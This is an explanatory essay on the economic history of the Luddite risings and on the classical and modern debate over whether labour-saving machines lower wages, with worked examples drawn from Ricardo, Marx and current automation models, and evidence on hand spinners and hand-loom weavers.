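# The Luddite case against machines and the record of living standards since 1800

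## What did the Luddites object to?

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in night raids and open riots between 1811 and 1816, with the worst attacks in 1811 and 1812. Most knitted stockings in the Midlands, finished wool in Yorkshire, or wove cotton in Lancashire and Cheshire. Many of their threatening letters bore the name of Ned Ludd, an almost certainly legendary apprentice knitter who was said to have taken a hammer to his frame after being scolded for loose work.

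"Luddite" now means someone who opposes new technology. Conniff (2011), in *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, thinks this usage reflects confusion about who the original Luddites were. The word is also attached to an economic claim, the Luddite thesis, that machines that replace labour make workers worse off. The usual reply is that living standards have risen many times over since 1800 in the countries that mechanised. Artificial intelligence has revived this debate. Whether the reply works depends on what the Luddites objected to, and they did not all object to the same thing.

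### Three trades and their machines

The risings came during an economic slump. Britain's Orders in Council, a set of wartime rules begun in 1807, blockaded ports under Napoleon's control. The United States objected and in 1809 closed its own ports to British ships, so the Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool trades lost a large market. Then the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and food prices rose. Kevin Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' writings, says that machines were not the main threat to these workers, only the easiest target to reach.

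In Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, framework knitters made stockings on hand-worked frames, mostly in villages. Merchants known as hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. Few knitters owned a frame, and most owed rent on one whether or not they produced anything, as the historian Adrian Randall (2006) explains in *‘Engines of Mischief’*. The frames were not new technology, and the reference publisher EBSCO describes the machines smashed in Nottingham as Elizabethan in design.

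Some hosiers had started using a wider version of the frame to make stockings. A proper stocking, which the trade called "full-fashioned", came off the frame in one piece. The wide frame made a flat sheet of cloth, from which someone cut out stocking shapes and sewed them up the back. Knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute, but they objected to stockings made this way, called "cut-ups". Cut-ups were cheap, and the knitters thought them shoddy and bad for the trade's reputation. They also took less skill to make, so a hosier could give the work to women, or to "colts", who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

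Early in 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold, near Nottingham, pulled the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without ruining them. The hosiers refused to give way, and on 11 March a crowd broke fifty frames. By the following February the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, put the total at nearly 1,000, according to Hansard's report of the Commons debate of 14 February 1812. A letter to one hosier set specific terms, saying that no man in four nearby places would take out work unless it was "full price full fashion and proper price and size". The knitters also believed that the law was on their side. They read their royal charter of 1663 as allowing only full-fashioned stockings and permitting the destruction of frames that made anything fraudulent. Murray State University's pages on the Luddites list older statutes that textile workers also appealed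 to, including limits on untrained labour and on the number of looms one weaver could own.

Yorkshire's croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface, the nap, with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap by machine, and the shearing frame cut it. Parliament repealed the old rules against gig mills in 1809, and shearing frames then spread around Huddersfield. From February 1812, bands of men with blackened faces went from workshop to workshop. At James Brook's shop in Honley they smashed a shearing frame that he had already taken down out of fear of them, but left his other shears alone. Most small masters gave in, but the owners of large mills did not. In April, William Cartwright and a group of soldiers beat off an assault on his fortified mill at Rawfolds, and two of the attackers died. Later that month gunmen killed another mill owner,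 William Horsfall.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, the Luddites attacked power looms, which had become profitable for weaving coarse calico by 1811. Cotton weavers who worked at home expected the looms to end their trade, and their piece rates were already falling. Their attacks merged with food riots and often took place in daylight. On 24 April 1812, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms. The people killed in the fighting around another mill, at Middleton, included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, whose jobs were not threatened by the looms.

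### How the state answered

The government sent more soldiers than it had against any earlier domestic disturbance. Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) puts the number at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. Randall reports an estimate of perhaps 35,000, including the local militia. Magistrates ran networks of spies and, Randall thinks, probably tortured suspects.

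Parliament had punished frame-breaking since 1788 with seven to fourteen years' transportation (forced exile to an overseas colony). *The Frame Breaking Act* of March 1812 made it a capital crime. It also required anyone with a rented frame in the house to report damage within days, because ministers suspected people of secretly allowing the raids. Opponents of the bill warned that witnesses who would not send a neighbour to Australia would be even less willing to send him to the gallows. Judges seem never to have hanged anyone under the Act, but they had other laws they could use. The National Archives counts seventeen men hanged at York in January 1813, three of them for Horsfall's murder. The history blog Luddite Bicentenary (2012) records that the court at Lancaster condemned eight people, four for the burning of Westhoughton and four for food riots and robbery. According to Lancaster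 Castle's *Thomas Holden*, one was a boy of sixteen and another was a woman of fifty-four who had stolen bread and potatoes. Nottingham's courts transported seven men by the blog's count and five by Randall's.

The knitters also tried to change the law. Within days they collected more than 10,000 signatures for a bill to regulate their trade, and a parliamentary committee heard their case. The House of Lords rejected the bill in a single afternoon in July 1812. The Earl of Lauderdale, whose speech Luddite Bicentenary reprints, opposed any minimum wage, arguing that masters would discharge their men whenever work was slack. The Victorian Web quotes Lord Liverpool, prime minister from that June, as saying that in such cases the legislature "should leave everything to find its own level".

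### Hatred of machines, or bargaining by riot?

Hobsbawm argued that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot", a way to press an employer over wages for people who had few other ways. He wrote his essay against the older view that the Luddites hated labour-saving machines as such and fought a blind, hopeless battle against progress. Knitters worked singly or in small groups across dozens of villages and had no strike fund, so a strike would fail as soon as a hungry neighbour took the work. Breaking the frames prevented anyone else from using them and made the employer bear the loss. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that hosiers who rented out frames had their knitters under complete control, and that breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce the hosiers. Northumberland miners had used the same method in the 1740s, when they burned pit-head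 machinery and won a sizeable pay rise, and nobody thinks they objected to the machinery itself.

The order of events in the Midlands fits this account. Hosiers agreed in March 1811 to recommend the old prices for full-fashioned work, and the summer was quiet. The agreement broke down in the autumn and the raids began again. New talks in November and December brought a lull, which ended when it became clear that many hosiers would ignore the terms. At Bulwell the raiders smashed the wide frames in one house and spared the standard ones. Elsewhere they broke frames only because the owner paid reduced prices. Hostility to a new device would not explain the lulls or the attacks on frames whose owners underpaid.

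Yorkshire fits it much less well. A letter told a Mr Smith near Holmfirth to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" by the end of the following week or lose them, and named no wage at which he could keep them. Letter writers told a Stockport manufacturer that they wished him no injury but would destroy his dressing machines and steam looms whoever owned them. Randall calls the Yorkshire conflict "much more directly that of man versus machine". Hobsbawm accepted that workers felt real hostility to labour-saving machines, but argued that it was selective and weaker in practice than legend has it. Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning jennies of up to twenty-four spindles and wrecked the bigger ones, which suited only factories. Printers caused little trouble over power presses after 1815. Coal hewers, who often rioted, mounted no important resistance to new methods that left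 their own position untouched.

Hobsbawm seems right about the Midlands, while in the north the older view that the Luddites opposed the machines themselves still seems to hold, though their opposition was not blind. Croppers and weavers there wanted particular machines gone because they expected to lose their living to them. Hobsbawm adds that David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, thought such opposition well founded. The Midlands knitters objected that hosiers were using a familiar machine to cut piece rates and replace trained men with cheaper workers. Both complaints are claims about what happens to workers, and evidence can bear on them.

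### Four claims in one

On 27 February 1812 the House of Lords debated whether machinery harmed workers, and Hansard reports both sides. Lord Byron, the poet, used his first speech in the Lords to oppose a bill imposing the death penalty for frame-breaking. He said that one kind of frame let a single man do the work of many, which put the rest out of work, and that its product was inferior. He allowed that in good times the machines might have enriched the master without hurting the servant, but said that in a slump, with goods "rotting in warehouses", they made the distress worse. Lauderdale also opposed the bill, but he thought the Luddites were wrong about their own interests. He said every improvement in machinery benefited workers in the trade concerned, because within "a very short time" it increased the demand for labour. Neither man offered any figures for wages.

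The Luddite thesis combines at least four claims: that displaced workers lose, that workers in general lose, that work gets worse, and that the harm is lasting. Any of these can be true while another is false. Four measures help test them.

The real wage is pay adjusted for the cost of living. If a weaver's pay rises from 10 to 12 shillings a week while the prices of the things he buys rise by 30 per cent, his real wage falls by about 8 per cent, because 1.20 divided by 1.30 is about 0.92. Some masters in Nottingham reduced the real wages of their knitters more directly, by paying them in shoes, cloth or food at inflated prices. One of the town's MPs estimated in the Commons debate that a nominal 20 shillings paid this way was worth about 15.

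Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Ten knitters who make 100 pairs of stockings a week produce ten pairs each, and if wide frames raise the total to 150, they produce fifteen each.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that workers receive as pay; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. Suppose that those ten knitters are the whole economy, that a pair always sells for a shilling, and that yarn is free. Before the wide frames, the knitters together earn 60 of the 100 shillings of income, a labour share of 60 per cent. Afterwards they earn 75 of 150, or 50 per cent. Each knitter's pay has risen by a quarter, from 6 shillings to 7½, but the labour share has fallen because productivity has risen by half.

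A counterfactual is what would have happened without the machines. If pay rose to 7½ shillings but would have reached 8 without the wide frames, the frames cost each knitter half a shilling, even though he is better off than he was. If pay fell from 6 shillings to 5½ in a slump that would otherwise have taken it to 5, the frames helped. The comparison is hard to make because nobody can observe the world without the machines. In 1811 and 1812, for example, a trade war and two bad harvests hit the same workers as the machines did, so the effects are hard to separate.

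Each claim then calls for its own evidence:

- Displaced workers lose. The test is what knitters, croppers and hand weavers earned before and after, and whether they found other work, compared with people of similar skill whose trades no machine had entered. National averages can hide the answer completely, because these groups were a small part of the workforce.
- Workers in general lose. Here the evidence is real wages and employment across all occupations, along with the labour share. The women and colts who got work on wide frames belong in the sum, and so does every labourer who bought cheaper stockings.
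- Work itself gets worse. Hours, injuries, child labour, skill and control over one's own day all count. Hobsbawm notes that the standard of life these workers defended included freedom and dignity as well as wages. No series of wages can register that loss, though higher pay may make up for some of it.
- The harm is lasting. This is a matter of dates: how many years passed before workers were as well off as they would have been without the machines. Lauderdale's "very short time" is a prediction that one can check. A cropper aged thirty in 1812 turned sixty in 1842, and a recovery that began after that came too late for him, whatever it did for his grandchildren.

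The fact that people are richer now is strong evidence against one version of the thesis, that machines permanently lower the wages of workers in general, because two centuries of mechanisation have been plenty of time for that effect to appear. It is weak evidence about what happened to displaced workers, who may have lost everything while the average rose. It also does not show whether work became worse, or whether the harm lasted five years or fifty. Average income includes profits and rents, so it can rise for decades while wages stand still.

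The Midland knitters wanted a price list and limits on untrained labour, in a trade that would have kept its frames. The right comparison for them is therefore with a Nottingham that had the same machines but different terms. The wealth of later generations cannot show whether the knitters would have done better under those terms.

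## How can a machine lower or raise wages?

In 1812 Lauderdale told the Lords that machinery soon increases the demand for labour. Many economists would have agreed with him, including David Ricardo. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour", and in March 1820 he wrote to correct a younger economist, J. R. McCulloch, who had suggested otherwise. McCulloch gave way and wrote an article arguing that no improvement in machinery could reduce wages. By the time it appeared, Ricardo had changed his mind. The third edition of his *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, which went on sale in May 1821, had a new chapter, "On Machinery". In it he wrote that the workers' belief that machines often harm them "is not founded on prejudice and error". McCulloch was appalled. He told Ricardo, in a letter printed in *The Works and Correspondence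 of David Ricardo*, that if this reasoning was sound, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book".

Nobody knows exactly what changed Ricardo's mind. Piero Sraffa, who edited his works, traces the change in the *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. In the autumn of 1820, Ricardo was writing notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, and remarked that a capitalist does not care whether his money goes into wages or machines, but that the difference matters enormously to workers. A friend credited the change, in his diary, to an objection he had raised over dinner. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think events are a likelier cause, above all the spread of power looms and the angry protests of hand weavers in 1818 and 1819. That is plausible, but Ricardo's chapter rests on an invented example.

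### Ricardo's example

A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools (fixed capital) and £13,000 is in the food and other necessaries that support his workers for a year (circulating capital). Over the year the workers produce necessaries worth £15,000. He takes £2,000 as profit, 10 per cent on his capital, and uses the other £13,000 to pay for the next year's labour, so he can repeat this indefinitely.

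One year he sets half the men to building a machine while the other half produce necessaries as before.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The machine is worth £7,500, so the capitalist still owns £20,000 and makes £2,000 a year. But the fund from which he pays wages has fallen 58 per cent, from £13,000 to £5,500, and he can no longer support most of his workers. Ricardo wrote that he had been wrong to suppose that whenever a society's net income (profits and rents) rises, its gross income must rise too. Landlords and capitalists live on the net income, while workers depend on the gross.

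In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the Oxford economist Nassau Senior restated the case in numbers of men instead of pounds. He imagined twenty men who produce enough in a year to support twenty-six. Their employer takes ten of them off this work for a year to build a machine that, with seven men to run it, produces enough to support only thirteen. Senior saw that the expense of building the machine causes the harm, and that its productive power is a benefit to set against that expense. If the machine produced enough to support thirty, the wage fund would grow as soon as it started work. If the employer had built it out of his own profits, the workers would have lost nothing even during the building.

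Ricardo's example needs an employer who pays for the machine out of the wage fund, and a machine so unproductive that total output falls. Senior did not believe that inanimate machinery had ever reduced a country's output. He pointed out that cotton cloth made for the home market had risen from 227 million yards a year in 1816–1820 to 400 million in 1824–1828, while power looms were spreading. Ricardo's example therefore seems wrong for the cotton industry. Senior did accept another of Ricardo's examples, in which a farmer replaces men with horses and feeds the horses what the men used to eat. He thought this was happening in Ireland and causing much of the distress there.

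Ricardo opposed stopping the machines and was fairly hopeful about the longer run. He argued that machines make goods cheaper, so a capitalist who lives as he did before can save more and use the savings to hire. These yearly savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the income first lost, after which workers would be better off than before. Like Lauderdale, he did not say how many years "soon" meant. He explained that he had supposed a sudden invention for clarity, but that real inventions come gradually and mostly absorb new savings rather than money that already pays wages. He also warned that a country which discouraged machines would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of the country's own people. But he expected employers to put a growing share of each addition to capital into machines, so that the demand for labour would rise more slowly than capital did.

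### The classical reply, and Marx's objection

McCulloch thought the only question was whether a machine made goods cheaper, and that the inquiry into gross and net income was irrelevant. He argued that nobody would install a machine unless it lowered prices, and that every class would gain from lower prices. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) traces the development of this argument, which is usually called the theory of compensation, a name Marx later gave it. McCulloch imagined an invention that let a tenth of the workers make all the cotton goods the country was buying, and cut the price by nine-tenths. He argued that the other workers would keep their jobs because people would buy far more cotton at that price. Even if people did not, they would spend their savings on other goods, and the trades that made those goods would hire the displaced workers. In his account,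 lower costs also let people save more, which adds to the capital that employs labour. Workers would also be needed to build the machines, which McCulloch complained that the Swiss economist Sismondi had forgotten.

Ricardo answered that cheap goods benefit "every class of buyers as buyers", but that a machine may reduce the number of people who can buy. In another of his invented examples, a manufacturer produces 10,000 yards of cloth at £2 a yard, pays 9,000 yards' worth to labour and keeps 1,000, worth £2,000. With a machine that costs no more than his previous outlay, he produces only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500 of them. Although the price falls to £1 10s. a yard, his profit rises to £2,250, while at most 1,500 yards remain for labour. McCulloch objected that the price could hardly fall when there was so much less cloth to sell. Ricardo conceded that it might rise for a time, but said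 this would not help the workers, since nobody would be producing anything else in place of the missing cloth.

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx denied that a machine frees any money to employ the workers it replaces. He imagines a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 workers at £30 a year each and spends another £3,000 on raw material. The manufacturer dismisses fifty workers and spends their £1,500 on a machine. He still spends £6,000, but only £1,500 of it now goes on wages, and the rest goes on material and the machine. If the machine cost £1,000 instead, the remaining £500 could rehire about sixteen of the fifty, or fewer once he had bought material for them to work on. Building the machine employs mechanics, but fewer people than it displaces, because its price also covers materials and the machine-maker's profit. The machine also lasts for years, so the mechanics will be idle unless another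 manufacturer replaces his workers too. The fifty dismissed workers become "non-buyers", and the people who used to supply them with food and clothing may also lose work.

These accounts stop at the year of purchase, which makes compensation look smaller than it is. Suppose the machine lasts ten years. After the first year, the factory saves £1,500 a year in wages and loses £150 a year to wear on the machine, so the same carpets cost about £1,350 less to make than before. That money goes to the owner or his customers, and whatever they spend it on gives somebody work. Marx allowed for this when he wrote that the lost demand might be "compensated by an increase from some other quarter". He also agreed that machines can increase employment in other industries, as spinning machines did for a time among hand weavers.

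*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) formally models a similar idea about lost buyers. Each firm that replaces workers with AI saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI, but the people it lays off spend less, which reduces firms' revenue. The basic version holds wages fixed and leaves out gains in productivity and quality, so it cannot show whether such gains would outweigh the lost spending.

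Marx had a stronger argument when he asked who receives the compensation. A carpet-maker whose one skill has lost its value can enter only the worst-paid, overcrowded trades. The better openings go largely to young people starting work. Marx also doubted that there were many such openings. In the 1861 census for England and Wales, he counted 94,145 people in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways together, compared with 1.2 million servants, out of some eight million people with an occupation. McCulloch had conceded that labour would be in full demand again only once workers had had time to move to new jobs. He assumed this would not take long, but had no figures to support that.

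### The lump of labour

Critics often accuse people who fear machines of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that each job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. This is a fallacy because the amount of work depends on what people want and can pay for, and both can grow. Adam Smith observed that the stomach limits how much food anyone wants, but the desire for conveniences and ornaments "seems to have no limit or certain boundary".

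Ricardo quoted that sentence with approval in the chapter on machinery, and he told McCulloch that the inclination to consume is unlimited. He could hold both views because unlimited wants do not guarantee anyone's wages. Suppose that 1,000 weavers earning 20 shillings a week lose their work, and that households would hire them all as servants, but at 10 shillings. Every weaver finds a job, so the amount of work was not fixed, but their pay has still halved. The pay of existing servants probably falls too, since they now compete with the weavers.

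Ricardo had relied on much the same mechanism in his letter of 1820, when he still defended machinery. If steam engines pushed wages down, he argued, men would become cheaper than engines, and other employers would have no reason to install them. This protects jobs by lowering pay. Showing that machines do not cause permanent mass unemployment therefore does not settle how they affect wages.

### When does a mechanised trade keep its jobs?

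McCulloch's argument about cotton depended on how much more cotton people would buy when the price fell. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1.5, a 1 per cent fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 1.5 per cent.

Suppose a machine multiplies output per worker by a factor *A*, and competition brings the price down in step, to 1/*A* of what it was. If *e* is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of *A*^*e*. The number of workers the trade needs is its sales divided by its output per worker. Employment therefore changes by a factor of *A*^*e* ÷ *A*, which is *A*^(*e* − 1). When output per worker quadruples, so that *A* = 4, the price falls to a quarter and the results are these:

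| Elasticity *e* | Quantity sold | Employment in the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | doubles | 4^(−0.5) = 0.5, so it halves |
| 1 | quadruples | 4^0 = 1, so it stays the same |
| 1.5 | rises eightfold | 4^0.5 = 2, so it doubles |

Ricardo described the case in the first row. If the same labour could make four times as many stockings and people wanted only twice as many, he wrote, some stocking-makers would have to go. Senior found a more extreme case in Birmingham, where a small device let one man cut as many corkscrews as sixty had before. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales would rise nearly eightfold, but the trade would still need only about eight of every sixty workers. Senior thought corkscrews were a rare exception, however. He guessed that cotton and printing each employed ten times as many people as they would have without spinning jennies and movable type.

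McCulloch in effect assumed that *e* is at least 1 for ordinary goods, because most people were poor and would buy many more clothes if they could afford them. That was a fair guess about cotton in 1821, but it does not hold for all goods at all times. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 2,000 hours of work with the first mules, around 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795. Output had to grow nearly sevenfold to keep the same hours of work in spinning. Demand can grow that much while cloth is scarce and expensive. Once most households have enough shirts, the elasticity falls, so the same trade may add workers for decades and then shed them, even if it keeps using the same kind of machine.

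The formula also assumes that buyers get the whole benefit. If a manufacturer without competitors kept his price the same, sales would not grow, and in the example he would need only a quarter of his workers. The formula does not show who holds the jobs or what they pay. Even if the Nottingham hosiers had sold enough cut-ups to keep every frame busy, the trained knitters would still have had a grievance about the colts.

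### Tasks, productivity and the labour share

The elasticity formula deals with one trade. To find what happens to wages across an economy, many economists now use a model from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). It treats production as a set of tasks that either people or capital can perform. Making cloth, for example, involves spinning, weaving, finishing, repairing the machines and keeping the accounts. Automation moves a task from people to capital, which lowers the demand for labour in some ways and raises it in others.

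The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task. Workers who did that task must compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when machines lower costs. Output expands, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines do not do, in the same industry or elsewhere. When machines spun yarn cheaply in the late eighteenth century, hand weaving expanded greatly and employed many former spinners. Later the power loom took over weaving too, and hand weavers' wages collapsed.

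A mediocre machine can be worse for wages than an excellent one. Suppose a worker costs £10 per batch of work. A machine that costs £9.90 per batch and one that costs £2 both displace the worker, but the first saves 10 pence a batch and the second saves £8. Only the second makes goods much cheaper or leaves anyone with much more to spend on other labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind "so-so" automation.

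Technology can also create new tasks, which are kinds of work that did not exist before and in which people have the advantage over machines, such as driving a locomotive or operating a telegraph in Marx's day. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income. Automation always lowers labour's share, but it can raise or lower the demand for labour.

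A machine can raise output per worker and still lower wages, because employers base pay on what one more worker would add, the marginal product of labour, and this can fall while the average rises. Suppose ten porters together shift 100 crates an hour, and an eleventh would shift ten more. The owner installs a conveyor belt, and the ten now shift 200. Their average output has doubled to twenty crates, but the belt does most of the carrying, so an eleventh porter would add only two. If other porters are looking for work, the owner need not pay any of the ten more than those two crates are worth. In the Cobb–Douglas function, a formula that economists often use to describe production, the average and the marginal product always move in proportion, which makes it easy to overlook cases like this. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation tends to widen the gap between the two. They add that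 where employers and workers bargain, wages also depend on bargaining power. If workers have little, firms can keep most of the gain even when a technology makes labour more valuable.

A piece of arithmetic connects all this to national statistics. It follows from the definition of the labour share that the average wage is always

wage = labour share × output per worker.

In an economy where output per worker is £100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, the average wage is £60. If automation raises output per worker by 10 per cent, to £110, and lowers the labour share to 54 per cent, the wage becomes 0.54 × £110 = £59.40, 1 per cent less than before. The wage falls because the labour share has shrunk by a tenth, and 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. If productivity had risen by 20 per cent with the same fall in the share, the wage would have risen to £64.80. These wages are measured against the prices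 of everything the economy produces. If food prices rose faster than other prices, workers who spent most of their pay on food would be worse off than calculated here.

Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls, and Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that they usually do. They show that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages. They estimate that twelve rich countries, including the United States and Britain, are above that level, and that the decline in the American labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

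The theoretical point is sound, but the estimates seem fragile because they depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes if one counts capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Autor and Kausik also stress that their result assumes competition and concerns average wages, so pay in some sectors may fall. They would expect wages to drop too if the labour share dropped because large firms had gained the power to raise prices.

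In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker, but wages can again rise or fall, because the change in the wage equals the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. When AI mostly complements labour, wages rise although the labour share falls, and when AI is a perfect substitute for labour, wages fall. Ricardo described the extreme case in a letter to McCulloch in June 1821, writing that if machinery could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour".

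### Could the winners pay the losers?

In the example where wages fell by 1 per cent, each worker lost 60 pence, and the owners' income per worker rose from £40 to £50.60. The owners could have given each worker the 60 pence back and still been £10 per worker better off.

Economists judge such a change in two ways. It is a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses, a standard that a machine will hardly ever meet if it takes away anyone's livelihood. The easier test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is whether the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The example passes this test, and the power loom very probably did too, given how much more cloth people had afterwards. Ricardo's capitalist would have had trouble passing it, because total output had halved and there was no surplus to share. Partly for this reason, later economists, including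 Knut Wicksell, thought Ricardo must have been wrong, since a competitive market should not waste output. Ishii notes that Paul Samuelson thought these economists had misread Ricardo, and that he praised the chapter for spoiling a false ideology of laissez-faire.

But a machine passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The test measures only whether the total has grown, and it treats a pound lost by a hungry weaver as equal to a pound gained by a mill owner. If no payment follows, the weaver is as poor as he would be had the machine failed the test. A pass gives him a good argument for a payment, since it shows that the money exists, but no reason to accept the machine without one.

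In practice, paying compensation means finding out who lost and how much, then raising the money from people reluctant to pay. No law in 1812 required the owner of a shearing frame to compensate the croppers it replaced. The croppers could apply to the parish for poor relief, which their neighbours funded through local rates whether or not they had gained from the machine.

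## What happened to workers whose trades were mechanised?

In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law collected answers to a questionnaire from 1,563 parishes, whose officers had reason to notice when work ran out because parishes paid for poor relief. Women could find only a little work or irregular work in 34 per cent of the parishes, and none in 14 per cent. Ben Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, traces much of this shortage to the end of hand spinning, which had employed more people than all the Luddites' trades combined.

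### Hand spinners

Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 per cent of the population, spun wool, cotton or flax on wheels around 1770. Nearly all of them were women who worked at home and fitted the spinning around farm work. In some seasons it was the only paid work they could get. The historian Craig Muldrew suggested 10 per cent for England, while an earlier calculation in the British Academy's *Stranded spinsters* put the number of spinners at more than 500,000.

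Between 1760 and 1830 machines raised a spinner's output more than a hundredfold. Women who spun cotton lost their work first, and those who spun wool and flax lost it later. In 1851 the new textile factories employed only a small share of the population, less than 1 per cent, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find something else to do.

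Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compares what observers wrote about women's work at different dates. Arthur Young, a writer on farming who toured England around 1770, found work for women widely available, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor, found only a handful of places where women's work was scarce or seasonal. The latest source is the answers that parishes gave to a commission in 1834. Young and the commission mostly covered different places, so Schneider also looked at the places that appear in both. More than 40 per cent of these had spinning in Young's time, and only one was short of work for women. In 1834 none of them reported any spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth said the work was seasonal.

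Sources of this kind can show that spinning vanished from a place and that women there were short of work, but not how many women were idle, for how many weeks of the year, or what their families lost. "Little work" may have meant different things to different parish officers, many of whom had strong opinions about the Poor Law. Comparing two dates does not settle the cause either, because the population roughly doubled between 1770 and 1834 and farming slumped after the wars with France. The best evidence on the cause is that some parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, also quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who wrote in the 1820s that Cotswold villages had decayed because they no longer spun wool for the blanket makers of Witney.

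*Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), which draws on more than 2,200 observations, dates the harm from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s. Eden's fairly positive reports of 1797 suggest that the harm was at first limited to some districts, perhaps because wool and flax were slower to mechanise. In the worst-affected places, work for women may not have recovered for at least fifty years after hand spinning of cotton ended.

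Many historians have played this episode down. J. H. Clapham wrote in 1926 that other rural sidelines had replaced spinning, but Schneider and Vipond (2023) point out in *The Past and Future of Work* that he offered no evidence. Others have argued that women left paid work because they preferred to keep house. The parish answers count against this, since they describe a shortage of work rather than of women willing to do it.

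### Hand-loom weavers

The machines that took spinning work from women made hand weavers prosperous for about twenty years. Factories turned out more yarn than the existing weavers could use, so manufacturers bid up their pay. Weaving cotton was easy to learn and cost little to take up, and the number of hand weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. Allen finds that a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer around 1770, and two or three times as much in the best years, during the wars with France.

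Hand weavers' pay collapsed in the early nineteenth century. In the wage series Acemoglu and Johnson use, a hand weaver earned 240 old pence (£1) a week in 1806, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 he earned 99 pence, less than the factory worker's 124, and by 1830 he earned 75. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would have bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaging the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat it could buy. The weavers who gave evidence wanted help and may have exaggerated, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

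Most of the fall in pay came before there were many power looms. Britain had about 14,000 of them in 1820, when 240,000 people still wove cotton by hand. Allen's figures for speeds and working hours imply that a power loom then wove less than twice as much in a week as a good hand weaver. Together, the power looms therefore did the work of perhaps 25,000 people, about a tenth of the trade. Something else must also have lowered pay, and one likely cause is that 56,000 more people had taken up hand weaving since 1806. Power looms better explain why pay never recovered, since by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them and the newer models were much faster.

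Some weavers stayed in their badly paid trade because they disliked the factories enough to accept less money at home, but most had few alternatives. Cotton factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and mill owners preferred women, who cost less. Spinning was already mechanised, no other industry was booming in Lancashire, and enclosure, the conversion of common land to private farms, had made it harder to return to farming. Weavers made up for lower piece rates by working longer. In the good years a weaver might work four days a week, but by the 1830s he probably worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. This put more cloth on the market, which must have pushed the rates down further.

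Weavers petitioned Parliament for decades, chiefly for a legal minimum wage, and never got one. Their complaints peaked in 1818 and 1819, when many decided they would get nothing from Parliament until they had the vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform, and soldiers broke up the meeting in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The committee that measured the weavers' loss in flour and potatoes sat in 1835, when there were still at least 200,000 weavers.

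Allen argues that the weavers' high pay helped bring about the power loom. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, it sent the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. The slower machine could compete only because a factory could run it for twelve to fourteen hours a day, women worked it for less than a hand weaver earned, and another new machine prepared the yarn, so one woman could mind two looms.

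Allen then calculated the speed at which a power loom would have earned its owner a normal profit of 10 to 15 per cent. At the prices of 1800–1814, the loom needed 36 to 38 passes of the shuttle a minute, close to the speed Horrocks achieved. If hand weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, a standard piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and the power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to earn that profit. Inventors did not reach that speed until 1822, after years of learning from looms already in use.

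The Irish linen industry partly supports this. A cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, yet in the 1840s manufacturers in Ulster still employed hand weavers, whose wages were very low. After the Famine, wages rose and power looms spread.

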